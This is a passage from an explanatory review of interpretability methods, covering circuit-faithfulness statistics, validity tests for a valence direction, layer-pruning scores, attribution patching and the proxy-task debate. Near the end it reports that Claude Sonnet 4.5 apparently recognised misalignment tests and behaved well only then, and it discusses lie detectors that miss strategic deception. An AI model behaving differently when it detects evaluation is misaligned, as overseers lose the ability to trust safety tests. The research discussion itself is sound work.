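An efficient version uses imaginary bets. For each possible value of the true average, a separate gambler starts with $1 and bets against that value, at odds that would be fair if it were correct. If the value is correct, its gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20. The interval contains every value whose gambler hasn't yet reached $20. The interval shrinks quickly when the results vary little.

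Asiaee tried this on circuits for the name task in GPT-2, copying their activations from a normal run into a run on an altered prompt. A circuit of 13 attention heads restored an estimated 97.2% of the normal behaviour. It took 1,875 prompts to establish that the true figure was above 90% with a simple confidence sequence, but only 102 with the betting method. A circuit of three heads restored an estimated 96.4%, and 110 prompts were enough to establish that its true figure was also above 90%.

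These figures depend on clipping, which counts any result above 100% as 100% and any result below 0% as 0%. If a circuit restores 300% on one prompt and 60% on another, the clipped average is 80%. Clipping simplifies the statistics, but it hides cases where a circuit has a stronger effect than the full model. Miller and colleagues found that such cases are common in this task.

The choice of intervention also matters. Asiaee cut a layer of a digit classifier from 512 units to 256, then compared the smaller network with the original while swapping units' activations between images. The two networks gave the same answer 99.0% of the time when each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, but 68.9% of the time when the chance was 50%. More runs would make either figure more precise, but wouldn't show which one to use. Asiaee acknowledges that the intervals around such figures don't guarantee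 that the chosen measure captures the mechanism of interest.

Searching for the largest effect also makes an ordinary interval too narrow. A simple remedy is to divide the 5% error rate among all the components, which makes the fixed-sample intervals about 39% wider when there are 32 layers. These intervals still don't account for the uncertainty from testing only a few components or models. To estimate that uncertainty, a researcher can recalculate the rank correlation on random resamples of the components. It is better to resample whole models, since layers of the same model aren't independent.

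### Does a direction represent what its label says?

Sometimes researchers claim that a direction in a model's activations has a particular meaning, such as "valence", or how good or bad things are for the model. They score an activation by taking its dot product with that direction. Psychologists face a similar problem when they decide whether a questionnaire measures anxiety, and they distinguish several kinds of evidence. A measure has convergent validity if it agrees with other ways of measuring the same thing, and discriminant validity if it doesn't respond to things it isn't supposed to measure.

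*Same Outcome, Different Readout* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applied these ideas to language models moving through a text maze. At some point, an unavoidable wind carries the model's character to a tile worth either +15 or −15 points. The model gets a warning three moves earlier in some runs but not in matching ones. The direction is the difference between the average activations after good outcomes and after bad ones.

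To test convergent validity, they fitted the direction on runs that reported the outcome as a number and used it on runs that reported it in words. In Qwen3-4B, the chance of correctly telling a good outcome from a bad one fell only from 67.0% to 64.8%, so the direction kept 87% of its advantage over guessing and wasn't just responding to the characters "+15".

The direction did worse on discriminant validity. If it represents how good the actual outcome was, an earlier warning shouldn't matter once the transcript reports the result. But when the direction was fitted on runs with a warning and used on runs without one, accuracy fell from 83.0% to 58.0%, which left only 24% of its advantage over chance, even though both kinds of run ended with the same numerical report. Replacing a good warning with a bad one in the transcript, or the reverse, removed the average difference between good and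 bad outcomes and slightly reversed it. Swapping the report of where the character landed removed only 18% of the difference.

This counts against one interpretation of the direction, but not against every interpretation involving valence. On some theories, how good an outcome feels depends on what one expected, so a warning should make a difference. A discriminant test is therefore reliable only if we are right about what the measure should ignore.

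The causal results also depended on whether the test added the direction or removed it. Adding it at its natural strength changed 3.8% of the model's moves, compared with at most 1% for random directions of the same size and about 41% for a bad warning. The direction could therefore influence the model. But removing it at the selected layer only reduced the difference between the effects of good and bad warnings from 0.313 to 0.303, so the model's ordinary response to warnings hardly depended on the direction at that layer.

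Removing the direction at three layers reduced the difference by 2% before Li and colleagues trained the model on the maze with reinforcement learning, and by 19% afterward. A label may therefore fit one version of a model better than another.

By the same standard, Block Influence lacks discriminant validity as a measure of a layer's importance, because it depends on the length of the stream.

### The case for cheap scores

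Scores that are quick to compute can still be the right choice, because the alternatives are slow and sometimes worse. Hinostroza and colleagues compared measures for deciding which quarter of Llama-3-8B to remove. Using the cosine took 8.64 minutes on average, and using accuracy took 4.60 hours, about 32 times as long, which matches the model's number of layers. They estimate that using accuracy to remove half of a 70-billion-parameter model would take between 1.1 and 8.5 days on two high-end graphics cards, depending on the texts.

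The extra time improved results when the calibration data, the texts used for choosing layers, resembled the final tests. The table shows average accuracy over eight tests, on which the unpruned model scored 70.0%.

| Calibration data | Chosen by cosine | Chosen by accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Training questions from each test, with a separate pruned model for each | 59.5% | 67.5% |
| A mixture from all eight tests | 60.1% | 65.0% |
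| C4, a collection of web text | About 60% | 50.2% |

With C4 as calibration data, the causal measure did about 10 points worse than the similarity score. Layers that hardly matter for predicting the last token of a web text can be essential for answering exam questions. So a causal measure can also be a proxy, and a poor one if it measures the effect on the wrong task. The similarity score did about equally well with any calibration data, which is an advantage when you don't know how people will use the model.

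Other interventions didn't do better than the cosine either. With the mixed data, removing layers and measuring perplexity averaged 47.1%, and three methods that compared the model's outputs with and without each layer gave between 53.6% and 56.2%. Each of these methods took more than four and a half hours on average. Measuring the output directly helped only when the measure was close to what the final tests rewarded.

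Retraining can make the choice of score matter even less. Hinostroza and colleagues briefly retrained the pruned models and rescaled their results so that 0 meant guessing and 100 meant perfect accuracy.

| Share removed | Chosen by accuracy | Chosen by cosine | Chosen at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 60.5 | 59.6 | Competitive with both |
| 50% | 42.2 | 31.2 | 20.5 |
| 75% | 12.2 | 9.3 | 9.4 |

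At 25%, hours of extra computation gained less than a point of accuracy, which few people would find worthwhile. At 50%, the gain was 11 points. At 75%, the cosine was no better than random choice, although every model was close to guessing. Hinostroza and colleagues used the test questions to decide when to stop retraining, so all the results may be slightly too high, but this is unlikely to explain the 11-point gap.

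The cosine can therefore be good enough for light pruning, where retraining repairs most of the damage from a poor choice, but still be a bad explanation of what individual layers do.

### Gradients as a middle path

Attribution patching is a compromise between a similarity score and a full intervention. Its straight-line estimate goes wrong when the output follows a curve. For example, if the output depends on an activation *a* as 4*a* − *a*² and patching changes *a* from 0 to 1, the slope at 0 gives an estimated effect of 4, but the true effect is 3. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) found the same kind of curve for a connection whose effect the method overestimated. Across connections, the estimates explained only 27% of the variation in exact effects (R² = 0.27), and the exact effects were typically about half as large as the estimates. Yet the estimates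 still picked out useful circuits, as they did in MIB, so they can be good enough to choose which connections to keep even when they are too inaccurate to report as effects.

*When Attribution Patching Lies* found that most of the error comes from the squared term in the change, which is −1 in this example. One way to correct for curvature is to estimate this term with one extra computation, called a Hessian-vector product. Another is to average the gradient at several points between the two activations; MIB used five. In this example, the slope falls steadily from 4 to 2, so its average is 3, which is exactly right.

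Some errors make an important component look irrelevant. *AtP* identifies two causes:

- **Saturated attention:** An attention head scores the earlier tokens and turns these scores into weights that add up to 1. If a token has a weight of 0.001, the gradient predicts that raising its score by 10 would increase the weight by about 0.01. The weight would actually rise to 0.96. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) gives a rule of thumb for this: a small weight *w* becomes large only once its score has risen by about ln(1/*w*), or 6.9 in this case. The remedy is to recalculate the attention weights exactly and use gradients for the rest.
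- **Cancellation:** Suppose that a neuron raises the answer's logit by 5 directly and lowers it by 4 through later layers, for a total effect of 1. If the gradient overestimates the indirect part by 25%, the estimated total is zero. Among the worst cases that *AtP* corrected were neurons with direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times their total effects. The remedy is to set the gradient to zero at one later layer at a time, so that the two parts no longer cancel.

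These corrections reduce the errors but don't guarantee that an estimate is accurate for a particular component. *Whose Effect Is It?* cites a 2025 review that still lists the adequacy of the straight-line approximation as an open problem.

### Proposing candidates and confirming them

Another compromise is to use a score that is quick to compute to pick candidates, then test only those. Someone who wants to remove one of 32 layers could skip each of the 12 with the lowest Block Influence in turn, then remove the one whose absence does the least damage. This requires 12 tests instead of 32. In the hypothetical six-layer model, skipping the three lowest-scoring layers one at a time would show that layer 3 is crucial.

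Using a score to choose which layers to test works well for finding some dispensable layers, because overlooking a few others does little harm. It is a poor way to find all the important layers, because testing the candidates can expose bad suggestions but can't reveal layers the score missed. For example, someone who tests only the three highest-scoring layers will test layers 1, 2 and 4 and never discover that layer 3 is important.

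Testing a random sample of the rejected components can reveal important ones that the score missed. If 5% of thousands of rejected latents have a large effect, testing 59 at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one. If only one of 20 rejected layers is crucial, testing five gives a 25% chance of finding it, so it is better to test all 20. This is often practical because models have few layers, but testing every latent usually isn't.

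The researcher should also remove the candidates together, because self-repair can make each one look harmless on its own.

### Is success on a practical task enough?

If a score leads to a good pruned model, asking whether it explains anything may seem unnecessary. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by Neel Nanda and colleagues, makes a broader version of this argument. It recommends judging interpretability research by proxy tasks. These have objective results and stand in for a goal nobody can yet test directly, such as controlling future models. A proxy task is good if success on it would persuade you that you had made progress towards the goal.

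Their main example is their own work on SAEs. They spent much of 2024 improving how accurately SAEs reconstructed activations with few active latents, and later concluded that this work had taught them little about whether SAEs were useful. They learned more from practical tasks. For instance, they had expected classifiers built on SAE latents to work better on unfamiliar data, but found that this was mostly false. They decided to give SAEs lower priority, but still consider them useful for discovering unexpected things inside a model.

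They also argue that partial understanding can be enough. When Anthropic tested its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour, the rate was 0%, apparently because the model recognised the tests. The rate rose to about 8% when researchers subtracted from the model's activations a direction associated with recognising tests. The researchers didn't need a full account of how the model recognised a test, and SAEs gave no better results than this simpler method.

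Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a proxy task supports a wider conclusion only if researchers can rule out other explanations for that success that would fail on the real goal. They agree that SAE classifiers failed on unfamiliar data, but attribute this to training data that didn't determine which features would carry over. In their view, researchers can predict such failures if they state what their evidence can and can't distinguish.

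When a quarter of the layers were removed and the model was retrained, choosing layers at random worked nearly as well as choosing them by cosine. The model's recovery is weak evidence for the score, because almost any choice of layers may have worked. When half the layers were removed, the cosine choice scored 31.2 and the random choice 20.5, so the choice of layers did matter. Heavier pruning therefore gives better evidence that the cosine contains useful information, even though the more heavily pruned models performed worse.

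The Sonnet 4.5 result has a rival explanation too. Subtracting any direction might disrupt the model enough to make it misbehave, whether or not it had recognised the test. The Google DeepMind team acknowledges that such side effects are a central difficulty. Subtracting random directions of the same length is one way to check for them.

The two positions are closer than they first appear. The Google DeepMind team warns against optimising a proxy task too hard. Their example is a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions such as "I should lie now", which would do well on a benchmark full of admissions but miss strategic deception. They recommend regularly checking for such gaps and testing on different data, which also helps rule out rival explanations. Joshi and colleagues mainly add that researchers should say in advance which explanations a success would exclude.

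Knowing what a score responds to matters less when people can check the final result, as they can with a pruned model. Nobody can yet test a lie detector on a future model that deceives strategically, so confidence in the detector has to come from tests on current models. It therefore matters a great deal whether the detector responds to deception or to something that merely accompanies it in those tests.
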